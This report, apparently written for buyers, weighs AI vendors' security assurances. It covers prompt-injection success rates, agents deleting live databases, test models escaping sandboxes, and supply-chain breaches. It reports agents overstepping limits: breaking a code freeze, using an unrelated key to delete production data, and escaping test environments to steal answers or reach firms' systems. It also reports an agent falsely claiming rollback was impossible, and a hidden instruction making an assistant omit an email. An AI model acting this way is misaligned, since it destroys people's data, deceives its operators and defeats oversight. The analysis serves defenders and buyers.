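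Gray Swan's results show this kind of clustering. The older version of Shade succeeded in 0.39% of its attempts on Opus 5 with probes switched on. If every attempt had been independent and equally likely to work, 200 attempts per scenario would have broken about 22 of the 40 scenarios, but Shade broke only 11. Its roughly 31 successes therefore all came from the 2,200 attempts on those 11 scenarios, a success rate of 1.4%, more than three times the average. A buyer whose own use resembles one of the weak scenarios would greatly underestimate the risk by relying on the overall rate.

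The simple formula understates the risk because attackers also learn. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker may need hundreds of attempts to find the first attack that works, but only one or two against the next victim. Anthropic says in its card that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises it.

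Counting attempts can also mislead because many of them may be near-copies. The contest organisers removed only exact duplicates, which left a group of 63 near-identical attacks, all by one contestant, that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research suggesting that a large set of attacks may contain one attack repeated many times, and that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A vendor that says it has tested against a million attacks may have tried far fewer distinct kinds.

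Blocked attempts help if somebody acts on them. If a company shuts out a sender after ten blocked emails, an attacker with a 1% success rate per email has about a 10% chance of getting one through first, unless the attacker switches to a new address. Buyers therefore have reason to check whether a filter raises an alarm, as well as how much it blocks.

### What vendors and agencies concede

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection, like online scams, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025; quoted in Fortune, 2025). The post was about the browser it had launched two months earlier, whose agent clicks and types on the user's behalf. OpenAI also expected that finding attacks early and responding quickly would keep reducing the real risk, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect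 its Atlas AI browser*.

The NCSC gave a warning at least as strong in the same month. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* reports that the agency advises treating models as "confusable deputies", assistants that an outsider can trick into misusing their authority, and designing systems that limit the damage.

Vendors' staff had moved closer to that advice by March 2026. People from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and British and American government institutes co-wrote the contest paper by Dziemian and colleagues, which calls for building defences into the whole system because training the model is not enough. These statements are hard to reconcile with Microsoft's "You're protected" heading, though Microsoft promises less in the text beneath it.

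Vendors sometimes disclose weak results where readers can easily miss them. Simula's independent *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Claude Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that Anthropic had reported the decline quietly beneath a reassuring headline. It also found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's September card has the same fault to a lesser degree. Its summary describes the new model as the company's most robust on Gray Swan's benchmark, but the card doesn't disclose until page 86 that Shade succeeded in more than half its attempts. Anthropic did publish that number, however, and buyers can compare vendors only if they publish such results.

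### Do limits make a successful injection harmless?

Vendors can reply that the success rate matters less than it seems, because an attack does no serious harm if a second filter stops it or the hijacked assistant lacks the permissions to cause it. The NCSC also recommends these safeguards, and there is some evidence that they work.

In Anthropic's browser test, attackers made ten attempts in each of 110 environments. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, and with auto mode none did. That result is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.27%, which would produce no successes in 5% of such tests. The attackers had also written these attacks against an older model, so the test did not measure what someone could do after studying auto mode.

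Anthropic says an attack would have to defeat the two layers in auto mode independently. If each layer missed 10% of attacks, only 1% would get past both if the misses were unrelated, but 10% would if both layers missed the same attacks. Layers can also work against each other, as the filter against cyber misuse did when it sent coding requests to a model that was easier to hijack.

Fixed rules avoid this problem. Peters-Gill and colleagues built Multi-CaMeL, a rule-based safeguard for systems in which AI agents pass work to one another. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* reports that no attack succeeded on one benchmark, while on another the agents' task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than with separate safeguards for each agent. That is a modest loss if it holds up in commercial products. But the rules must also be correct. Researchers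 got data out of Copilot and Agentforce partly because a block on outgoing traffic failed and a list of trusted addresses included one that had lapsed.

Even under strict limits, an assistant can do harm with the permissions it needs. In one of the contest's scenarios, an employee asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a hidden instruction makes it mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. No data leaves the company, and the assistant uses only its permission to mark emails as read, which an email assistant would normally have. A vendor could remove that permission, but the assistant could still omit the deadline.

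## Do AI agents stay within the limits their vendors describe?

An agent that can change files and databases can do damage without an attacker. In the three most detailed first-hand accounts, from 2025 and 2026, a coding agent deleted a company's live database while working on something else. Each time, the limit that would have stopped it was missing, optional or only a written instruction to the model. All three companies got their data back, two of them because a supplier found copies that the customer could not see.

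### The limits on offer

Vendors describe five kinds of limit. Permissions decide what an agent can open or change. Approval requires a person to confirm a risky action before the agent takes it. Isolation keeps the agent on a test copy, away from live systems. Logs record what the agent did, and an undo function reverses it.

Vendors sometimes market these limits in sweeping terms. Replit, whose agent builds software for people who may not know how to code, billed itself as "The safest place for vibe coding", according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Vibe coding means having AI write software from plain-language requests. On the blog of Railway, which hosts other companies' software and databases, Abdelwahab told customers in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* that they get "a 48-hour grace period where you can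 undo deletions". Cursor, which makes a coding tool with a built-in agent, advertised "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands that would damage live systems.

As with filters, the reliability of these limits depends on how they are enforced. An agent told "never delete anything without asking" is less likely to delete something, but it still can unless its permission to delete is withheld. Customers can easily confuse the instruction with the permission setting.

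### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, which runs a community and events for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and by SaaStr's count he repeated the warning eleven times in capital letters. Around July 18, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and about as many company profiles.

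At the time, Replit gave each app a single database for both development and live use, so the agent's experiments ran on SaaStr's real records. SaaStr accepts some blame for not realising this. The code freeze was only an instruction, and Lemkin found no way to make Replit enforce it. On July 20, he reported that the agent had broken the freeze again seconds after he posted about the problem.

The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered his data. Neon, which supplied databases to Replit, describes the feature as restoring code and data together. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, explained that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", TechTarget reports. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on records that Replit could still restore.

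Masad called the deletion "Unacceptable and should never be possible", according to Fortune (2025). Within about three days, he announced separate development and live databases, better rollback and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. Heise's *Artificial intelligence* reported that Replit would compensate Lemkin and that existing customers would get the separation automatically. According to Replit's current documentation, a published app has its own live database. Separating the databases is a better repair than a sterner instruction because it works even if the model misbehaves. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a code freeze.

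In an earlier post, Replit told customers to "Never worry about losing your work again", but the text below covered only versions of their code. Its guide *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* now makes much the same promise for connected databases too.

### DataTalks.Club and the command nobody stopped

On February 26, 2026, Alexey Grigorev was moving a website to AWS with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He was also using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems to match a written plan. Terraform keeps a record, called a state file, of everything it manages. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (Grigorev, 2026) explains how the agent came to delete a different site, the live course platform of DataTalks.Club:

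1. To save $5 to $10 a month, Grigorev put the new website into the same setup as the course platform. Claude had advised him to keep them apart.
2. He had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore ran as if nothing existed and began creating duplicates of the live systems.
3. He stopped it, told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and gave it an archive from the old computer that contained the missing state file.
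4. The agent put the old file in place of the current one, which Grigorev didn't notice. Terraform's record now listed the live platform.
5. The agent announced that it would use Terraform's "destroy" command because this would be cleaner than deleting items separately. The command deleted everything on the record.

The platform had held two and a half years of students' homework and projects. The deletion also removed the automated backups. Grigorev paid for a higher tier of AWS support, which added about 10% to his bill, and AWS found a backup that did not appear in his account. AWS restored the database, including one table with 1,943,200 rows, about 24 hours after the deletion.

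Claude Code can ask for approval before it acts, and Terraform can list what it is about to delete. Grigorev had let the agent run Terraform without checking Terraform's plans. An approval prompt might not have helped, because he saw the agent announce the "destroy" command and thought it sounded logical. The announcement didn't show that the state file had changed. A person who approves a command needs to see its consequences, and in this case that meant reading Terraform's list of planned deletions, which included the live database.

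Neither Anthropic nor AWS seems to have broken a promise. Grigorev writes that the incident was his fault and mentions no reply from Anthropic. Anthropic's terms make customers responsible for activity under their accounts. AWS offered a setting that protects databases against deletion, which Grigorev switched on after the incident.

### How an agent exceeds its task with a valid key

Many agents work with an employee's own access. The employee clicks "allow" or stores an access key, a secret string that a program presents instead of a password. The system that receives the agent's requests checks whether the key is valid and what it permits, but not what the employee asked the agent to do. If a sales manager who can delete the whole customer list tells an agent to merge duplicate contacts, the agent can delete the list too.

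*AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) describes data that Nudge Security collected from its customers' systems. Among organisations with at least one agent, the median had seven, and about 44% had more than ten. Some platforms give each agent its own account, but agents often run on the access of whoever created them. The logs then show the employee's name, so an investigator can't easily tell the agent's actions from the employee's. An agent may also keep its access after its creator moves to another job.

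On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, with one request that took nine seconds. The company's founder, Jer Crane, had been using Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. He reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task on a test system when it hit a problem with its login details. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, searched for a key that would let it do so, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that key to manage web addresses, but it also gave full access to the company's Railway account.

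The agent broke no technical rule. In Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway says it honoured the agent's request as it would have for any other program with a valid key.

The 48-hour grace period should have made the deletion harmless, but Railway applied it only to deletions made through its website. Requests sent directly by a program took effect immediately. Railway's earlier post on the feature opened with a promise that didn't mention this exception. A code sample further down showed immediate deletion unless the request asked for a delay, but few customers would have read that far.

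Cursor's safeguards failed as well. Crane's project rules and, as far as he could tell, Cursor's own instructions told the agent not to take destructive steps unless the user asked. After the deletion, the agent wrote that it had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane calls this a confession, but a model composes such explanations afterwards from the text in front of it, so the statement is poor evidence of why the agent acted. The deletion itself is better evidence that the instructions were not enough. Crane also says that in December 2025 a Cursor employee admitted to "a critical bug in Plan Mode constraint enforcement". Cursor markets Plan Mode as restricting an agent to reading until the user approves. Crane's account, written about 30 hours after the deletion, records no reply from Cursor.

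At first, Crane had only a three-month-old backup. That Saturday, customers arrived at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Crane and Railway both confirmed that the data has since been recovered, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). The OECD monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, lists "significant data loss", but this was true only for a few days.

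Crane and Railway agree on the main facts but disagree about the key. Crane wrote that every Railway key had unlimited permissions. Railway replied that it offered narrower ones, down to a single project or environment, but conceded that its process for creating keys steered customers towards the broadest. Crane was still partly right, because Railway's levels limit where a key works but not what it can do there. Even at the narrowest level, a key for managing the live site's web addresses could apparently have deleted the site's data.

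Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Crane that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". The company then extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs and to the backups. It also made a new absolute promise about its connection for AI tools, saying that the tools are predefined, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". A fixed list stops an agent from doing anything that isn't on it, but the agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong database.

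### Binance and the hijacked AI tool

An intruder who takes over an agent gains the agent's access. On October 29, 2026, thieves stole about $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. According to Binance's preliminary account, the attack began when an engineer downloaded a malicious technical test during a fake recruitment process (Makhana Mornings, *Binance incident report*, 2026). Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026) reports that the attackers also used a tampered developer tool. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) reports that they had access to engineers' computers for months before using an internal AI tool to reach the wallet systems, and that the withdrawals ran for nearly four hours.

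The headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, puts most of the blame on AI. Ori Segal, a security executive, took a narrower view in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He argued that the only new element was the AI tool, which belonged to the victim rather than the attacker, and that none of the other steps needed AI.

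Segal's view fits the reported sequence better. Criminals were using fake job tests and tampered software long before companies had agents, and Binance's report does not show an AI planning or carrying out the theft by itself. But the new tool may still have mattered a great deal, because if it connected engineers' computers to the wallets, its permissions determined how much a thief could do with one compromised laptop.

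Binance's account is subject to independent review. It offers little evidence about vendors' assurances, because the tool was Binance's own and no outside vendor is known to have promised that it was safe. Binance has since rebuilt the affected systems and withdrawn the engineers' credentials, according to Cabral's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026). It has frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, 45% of the total. Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026) quotes Binance's co-chief executive as saying that the company has replenished 98% of the affected assets.

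### Indian organisations that had signed nothing

Some of the companies that agents have harmed were probably not the vendors' customers. On October 15, 2026, India's computer emergency agency, CERT-In, said in an advisory that several AI providers had voluntarily reported incidents involving their own models. During research and testing, the models had gone beyond their assigned tasks, reached the live systems of Indian organisations, and read business records that included personal and confidential data.

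CERT-In did not name the providers or the organisations, and its advisory does not describe the organisations as customers. They seem not to have been customers, because the agents got in with passwords and connection settings that the organisations had left exposed in public code repositories, application settings and loosely configured cloud accounts, not with access that a customer had granted. Even if one of the organisations held a ChatGPT licence, the provider was running a test, not the service that the organisation had bought. Vendors make their promises about permissions and approval in contracts and product documentation, so those promises did not protect these organisations.

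None of the affected organisations noticed the unauthorised access. In every case, the agent's provider found it in an internal review of its own logs and reported it. The organisations' logs may well have shown nothing odd, since an agent with a valid password looks much like an authorised user.

According to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a test. Anthropic disclosed three cases nine days later, one of which had gone undetected for months, and by mid-October its total was at least four, The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026) reports. Many of these tests measured hacking ability, which makes escape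 more likely than for an agent that files invoices. The failures still cast doubt on the assurances of any vendor that relies on isolation, because some of the best-resourced AI companies had built the environments.

### How often do agents go wrong?

The three database cases are well documented, but nobody has counted the agent runs in which nothing went wrong. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, while a post about an agent correctly fixing a login problem would have drawn almost none.

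If one agent task in a million ended in a disaster of this kind, and the world's agents carried out ten million tasks a day, there would be ten disasters a day. That is more than enough to fill the news, yet a company running 50 tasks a day would expect to wait about 55 years for its own. A company's own clean record is also limited evidence of safety. A company whose agents have completed 1,000 tasks without a disaster can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.3% per task. At 0.3%, a company running 50 tasks a day would expect about one disaster a week.

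Surveys don't show how often agents cause harm. Nudge Security, which sells software for tracking AI use, counts the agents its customers have and what those agents can reach. *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* (O'Flaherty, 2026) cites an Axios report that the agent-related breaches under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic may number in the tens of thousands. If that is right, the public cases are a tiny share of the total, but the figure doesn't show how serious the rest were or whether any involved a customer.

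The public cases also come from a narrow group. SaaStr, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS are small organisations, and in all three someone had given a coding agent a way to reach live data. Few of the cases involve large companies running agents in customer service or finance. Those companies may have better controls, or they may not publicise their failures.

### Which limits held

Railway's delay has the clearest record, because customers have since tested it by accident. In August 2026, one complained that every method of deleting a storage volume reported success but the volume remained. Railway's automated reply, in the thread *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), said that the deletion was waiting out a 48-hour delay that nobody, including staff, could shorten. Another customer, meirelon, in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, had kept repeating the delete command by two routes, including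 the one the PocketOS agent had used. The data remained, and Railway had already emailed a link for restoring it. Railway's software treats an agent's request the same way.

Delaying a deletion has an advantage over requiring approval, since nobody has to spot the mistake in advance. With a delay, Grigorev could have reversed his "destroy" command the next morning. Crane instead asked for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete on its own, such as a text message to the owner. That would probably have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, which nobody had asked for, but might not have prevented the one at DataTalks.Club, which the person in charge thought was correct.

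Backups also survived, but only those stored where the command that deleted the data could not reach them. Grigorev now keeps copies that Terraform does not manage, and every night an automated job restores the latest backup to a fresh database and checks that it works. He no longer lets Claude Code run Terraform commands or write files, so he reads each plan and runs the commands himself. This is the safest arrangement in any of these cases, but it gives up much of the convenience people buy an agent for.

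None of this helps when the harm cannot be reversed. Railway can restore a deleted volume, but no one can undo an agent's reading of the Indian organisations' records, and more than half of the money taken from Binance was gone before anyone could freeze it. Narrow permissions have to limit which data an agent can read and what money it can move before it acts.

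## How far do a vendor's assurances cover its own suppliers?

Even if its vendor is careful, a business can lose data through one of the vendor's suppliers, an app an employee has connected, or free software. Vendors make their firmest promises about suppliers that process customers' data under contract. They promise much less about other suppliers, connected apps and free software, through which the main incidents of 2025 and 2026 occurred.

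### The links behind an AI product

Suppose a software company sells an assistant that answers questions about its clients' sales records. Its engineers build much of the assistant from open-source components, free software that other people publish. Installing one component often installs several others it depends on. Many of the components used in AI come from PyPI, the public library of Python software.

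The assistant may reach its models through a gateway, a program with one interface that passes requests to several model vendors. A gateway does a similar job to a router such as OpenRouter, but companies often run gateways on their own servers. The gateway has to hold the company's account key for every model vendor it uses.

The clients then connect the assistant to Salesforce, email or chat. When an employee clicks "allow", that service issues an access token, which works in place of a password. The employee has already passed the login checks, so whoever presents the token later usually skips them. The assistant's maker stores a token for every client that connects, so an intruder who copies the tokens can enter all the clients' accounts without attacking any client directly.

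A poisoned component spreads differently because the victims download it themselves. If an attacker publishes a malicious version under the component's real name, every computer set to install the newest version will run the attacker's code.

### What vendors promise about each link

Subprocessors get the most attention in vendors' terms, as in Microsoft's arrangement with Anthropic. European data protection law goes further, requiring a firm that processes personal data for a customer to impose the same duties on its subprocessors and to remain liable to the customer if they fail. The buyer can therefore claim against the vendor, though the vendor's cap on liability may still apply.

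The developers of an open-source component are not subprocessors, because they never receive the customer's data when the component works as intended. They usually publish it under a licence that disclaims all warranties. A vendor that builds the component into a product is still responsible for the product, but only to the extent of its own contract.

Vendors generally treat connected apps as the customer's choice, as OpenAI does with outside tool servers. Their promises about prompts also give little assurance about the software they use for their own sales, hiring and IT support, since customers' prompts are not supposed to be in that software.

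| Case | Entry point | Who was affected | Time until someone stopped it | Did the assurances cover the link? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Access tokens that Drift held for its customers | More than 700 organisations | 12 days after the data theft began | Salesforce's did not, because customers had connected the app themselves |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | A publishing key stolen through a security scanner | No published count | 40 minutes or three hours, depending on the source | No, for companies using the free package |
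| Vercel, April 2026 | An employee's connection to Context.ai | A "limited subset" of Vercel's customers | At least several weeks | Vercel had no contract with Context.ai |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Other companies' business software | Anthropic, in an authorised test | The same day, according to Anthropic | Customers' conversations were not reached, so no promise about them failed |

### Salesloft Drift and the stored tokens

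Drift, owned by the sales software maker Salesloft, is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many of these companies had connected it to Salesforce to save conversations there. In August 2025, Google's threat investigators reported that an intruder had used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from Drift customers' Salesforce accounts between August 8 and at least August 18. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on August 20.

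The break-in had started much earlier. Mandiant, the Google incident response firm that Salesloft hired, found that an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing code, between March and June. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens.

The thief searched the copied records for more credentials, including AWS keys and passwords. Customers often paste credentials into support requests, and Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 104 of its own access tokens in the support records taken from its Salesforce account. The theft at Salesloft could therefore expose the customers of Salesloft's customers, who may never have heard of Drift.

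Salesforce said the theft did not come from a vulnerability in its platform. That is fair, since its systems accepted valid tokens, just as Railway's systems accepted the key an agent used to delete PocketOS's database. But a buyer who read only Salesforce's security promises would have missed this risk.

Sharing a supplier doesn't by itself make a breach more likely for any one customer. If a supplier has a 1% chance each year of having its tokens stolen, each of its 700 customers faces a 1% risk, and the average is seven victims a year. The average would be the same if each customer used a separate supplier with the same risk, but with one shared supplier there are no victims in most years and 700 in about one year in a hundred. A thief also gains far more from breaking into the shared supplier, so its risk may well be higher than that of a supplier with ten customers.

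### LiteLLM and the poisoned security scanner

On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, on PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code searched any machine that ran it for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to a web address that imitated LiteLLM's own.

The attackers had reached LiteLLM through a chain of earlier thefts:

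1. In late February, an autonomous AI bot stole a privileged token from the makers of Trivy, a free tool that scans software for security flaws, according to the security company Integrity360.
2. On March 19, a group called TeamPCP used what remained of that access to distribute a version of Trivy that stole credentials.
3. LiteLLM ran Trivy automatically whenever it built its software. The poisoned scanner copied the key with which LiteLLM published to PyPI.
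4. On March 24, the attackers used the key to publish their own versions of LiteLLM.

Three days later, they did the same to a package from Telnyx, a communications company. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes both attacks to the Trivy compromise, and Datadog's *Litellm And Telnyx Compromised On Pypi* (2026) traces the same campaign through two other software projects between Trivy and LiteLLM. Akamai (2026) reports that a ransomware group has since announced a partnership with TeamPCP, so criminals may use the stolen credentials long after the packages are gone.

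In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, acknowledge their own part and list three causes. All the steps for testing and releasing the software ran in one shared environment, so the Trivy scanner had access to secrets it didn't need. The release keys were long-lived. LiteLLM also had not "pinned" Trivy to an exact version, so the build system automatically installed the poisoned one.

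Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) says about three hours, with PyPI blocking the package at around 13:38 UTC. LiteLLM told users to check anything they had installed between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC, which would be very cautious if the package had been blocked by 11:20.

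Snyk puts LiteLLM's downloads at about 3.4 million a day. At that rate, there would have been roughly 94,000 downloads in 40 minutes, or 425,000 in three hours. These figures include older, safe versions and automated systems that repeatedly fetch the same package, so the number of companies affected was probably far lower.

LiteLLM did not say in its notice how many victims there were. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) says the attackers took credentials from "thousands of organizations", but this is weak evidence because the claim is second-hand. The paper also describes the entry point as a verified publisher's badge on a software marketplace, which conflicts with LiteLLM's account, and it pairs Stanford HAI's incident count for 2025 with the growth rate for 2024.

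The incident did not affect customers of LiteLLM's hosted service or users of its official ready-made image, which uses fixed versions of its components. The people at risk had installed the free package without specifying a version. Some had never chosen LiteLLM but had installed another AI tool that depended on it. A company in that position could have bought an AI product, checked the vendor's list of subprocessors and still not known that the product contained LiteLLM.

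Even on Snyk's timing, the poisoned packages were available for much less time than the Drift theft lasted. One likely reason is that anyone can inspect a public package, whereas a thief using a stolen token looks much like the app the token belongs to. LiteLLM now plans to wait before adopting new versions of the components it uses, and the short exposure suggests this precaution would work. Any company that waited a day before adopting new versions of LiteLLM would have avoided both malicious ones.

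### Vercel, Context.ai and one employee's click

Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, disclosed in April 2026 that an intruder had entered some of its internal systems. It traced the breach to Context.ai, which makes an AI office assistant. A Vercel employee had connected the assistant to a work Google account. The intruder used that connection to take over the account, then reached settings where some Vercel customers kept keys and passwords.

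Vercel lets customers mark settings as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading them back. It found no evidence that the intruder had read any settings marked this way, so the protection seems to have worked, but only for customers who had used it.

Context.ai said that Vercel was not its customer, but that at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted the assistant broad permissions. Context.ai had found and stopped an intrusion into its systems in March, weeks before Vercel's announcement, but at first it did not know that the intruder had probably taken users' tokens as well.

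Given Vercel's assurances, its customers could reasonably expect it to control what its staff connect to company accounts. They could not have found this link themselves, because a list of contracted suppliers would not include a tool one employee had signed up for.

### Who got into Anthropic's business systems?

In October 2026, AI agents got into some of Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. The agents belonged to Cathedral, a security startup that four former employees of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded months earlier. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral was working under Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure programme, which lets outsiders test the company's systems and report what they find. The test was therefore authorised, so the word "hacked" in some headlines can mislead.

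The agents exploited weaknesses in other companies' software that Anthropic uses for sales, human resources and IT, and did not break into Claude. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of these systems. It said that customers' conversations, Claude's responses, source code and model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) were never reached. It also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it had cut off access the same day, and that it had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws.

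Anthropic accuses Cathedral of overstating the national security implications and of not disclosing all its testing. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and had given up. If so, the 12 hours probably cover only the successful route.

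Cathedral, which has raised $160 million and has contracts with at least three federal agencies, gains from an alarming result. But Anthropic confirmed the central finding, even though it was embarrassing. By Anthropic's account, the same testers failed against software it had written and succeeded against software it had bought. This is one test by one team, and neither side has named the suppliers or the flaws, so other companies cannot tell whether they run the same software.

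Neither account shows Anthropic breaking a promise about customers' prompts. But sales systems may well hold other information about business customers, such as contacts and contract negotiations, which Anthropic's assurance about conversations does not cover.

### What decoy servers recorded

The Drift and Vercel breaches became public because somebody investigated them. Wiz, which sells cloud security, looked for attacks before any harm was done by setting up honeypots, decoy servers that imitate real ones and record what intruders do. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* covers honeypots running LiteLLM and other popular tools for building AI applications.

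Attackers exploited two flaws in the part of LiteLLM that connects models to outside tools. In June 2026, the US government added one of them to its list of flaws known to be exploited, and outside researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks that use that flaw. Intruders who got into a gateway searched the program's memory for its master key. They also checked which model was behind the gateway, which could help them decide whether to steal the account keys or use the model at the owner's expense. In an attack on another tool, the attacker hid a cryptocurrency miner in a folder named to look like part of Claude Code.

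Some attackers tried prompt injection, sending instructions meant to make an agent run a command. If the command ran, the server contacted an address the attacker controlled. Wiz did not capture the wording of these prompts but reconstructed it from what the decoys did and from published attack guides, so the wording is less certain than the attacks themselves.

Wiz did not publish the number of attacks or attackers, so its findings show that people are trying these methods but not how often. The decoys were also reachable from the internet, which a company's gateway need not be. Wiz sells tools for finding exposed AI systems, so it has an interest in making those systems sound dangerous. Still, intruders who know where LiteLLM keeps its master key have evidently studied the product, because casual scanning of the internet would not have shown them the key's location.

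### Are these AI failures?

These incidents are mostly ordinary failures of software supply. Attackers did not have to trick a model to steal Drift's tokens, publish a false version of LiteLLM or get into Vercel's systems. In 2020, well before businesses were buying chat assistants, attackers hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, and about 18,000 customers installed it. Verizon found that third parties had some involvement in 48% of breaches, a figure that covers suppliers of every kind.

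AI products can still make such failures worse, and the best evidence concerns keys. A gateway can hold a company's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Azure and Gemini, and may also have access to cloud systems and internal tools. Wiz calls this "credential concentration", and its decoys recorded attackers looking for those keys. Keeping keys in one place also lets a company replace or monitor them without finding copies in dozens of programs. Whether a gateway is safer overall depends on how well the company protects it.

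Assistants also request broad access because they are more useful when they can read more. A scheduling app needs only a calendar, but an office assistant works best with a person's email and files too. The loss is therefore larger if an attacker steals the assistant's token, as happened at Vercel.

The evidence that rapid adoption is to blame is weaker. Wiz found self-hosted AI software in 90% of the cloud environments it studied and says that most AI tools don't require a login by default, which suggests that many companies installed them before securing them. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, reports more than 95 million LiteLLM downloads a month. But LiteLLM's own mistakes, such as long-lived keys and an unpinned scanner, are common in software that has nothing to do with AI. None of these sources compares AI companies with similar firms that sell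 other software.

AI may matter more on the attackers' side. If Integrity360 is right, a bot committed the theft that eventually led to the LiteLLM incident, and Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic through the kind of software that nearly every company buys. A business that had never bought an AI product would be exposed to both kinds of attack.

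## What do certificates, audits and bug bounties prove?

On March 25, 2026, the day after attackers published poisoned versions of the AI gateway LiteLLM, its makers were still advertising the security credentials SOC 2 and ISO 27001 on their website. Buyers ask for such credentials because they can't inspect a vendor's systems themselves. Of the main schemes, only AIUC-1, a standard launched in 2025, calls for outsiders to attack the product regularly with methods such as prompt injection. None of these schemes confirms that a vendor has deleted a particular customer's prompts.

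### SOC 2 and the ISO standards

For a SOC 2 report, a vendor describes its system and controls, and an accounting firm examines them under the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The examination always covers security, and the vendor decides whether to add other topics, such as confidentiality or privacy.

In a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls were well designed on a single date. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually between three and twelve months. For example, if a vendor's policy is to cancel employees' access on the day they leave, a Type I auditor checks that the vendor has a suitable process, while a Type II auditor also checks when some of the people who left during the period lost access.

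An audit sample can miss a failure. If the vendor was late removing access for 5% of leavers and the auditor checks 25 of them, there is a 28% chance (0.95²⁵) that the sample includes none of the late cases.

ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for managing information security. An outside certification body checks that a company assesses its risks, chooses controls for them and reviews whether those controls work. ISO/IEC 42001 takes the same approach to managing AI. A company can meet it by showing that it has assessed the risk of prompt injection and decided what to do, even if one in a hundred such attacks on its assistant still succeeds. Zeltser makes the same distinction between the management system and the agent's behaviour in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, and notes that SOC 2 doesn't cover risks specific to agents either.

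| Check | Who examines the vendor | Date or period | Attacks using prompt injection? | Deletion of prompts? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SOC 2 Type I | Accounting firm | One date | No | Design of the process, if in scope |
| SOC 2 Type II | Accounting firm | A past period, usually 3 to 12 months | No | Sample of records, if in scope |
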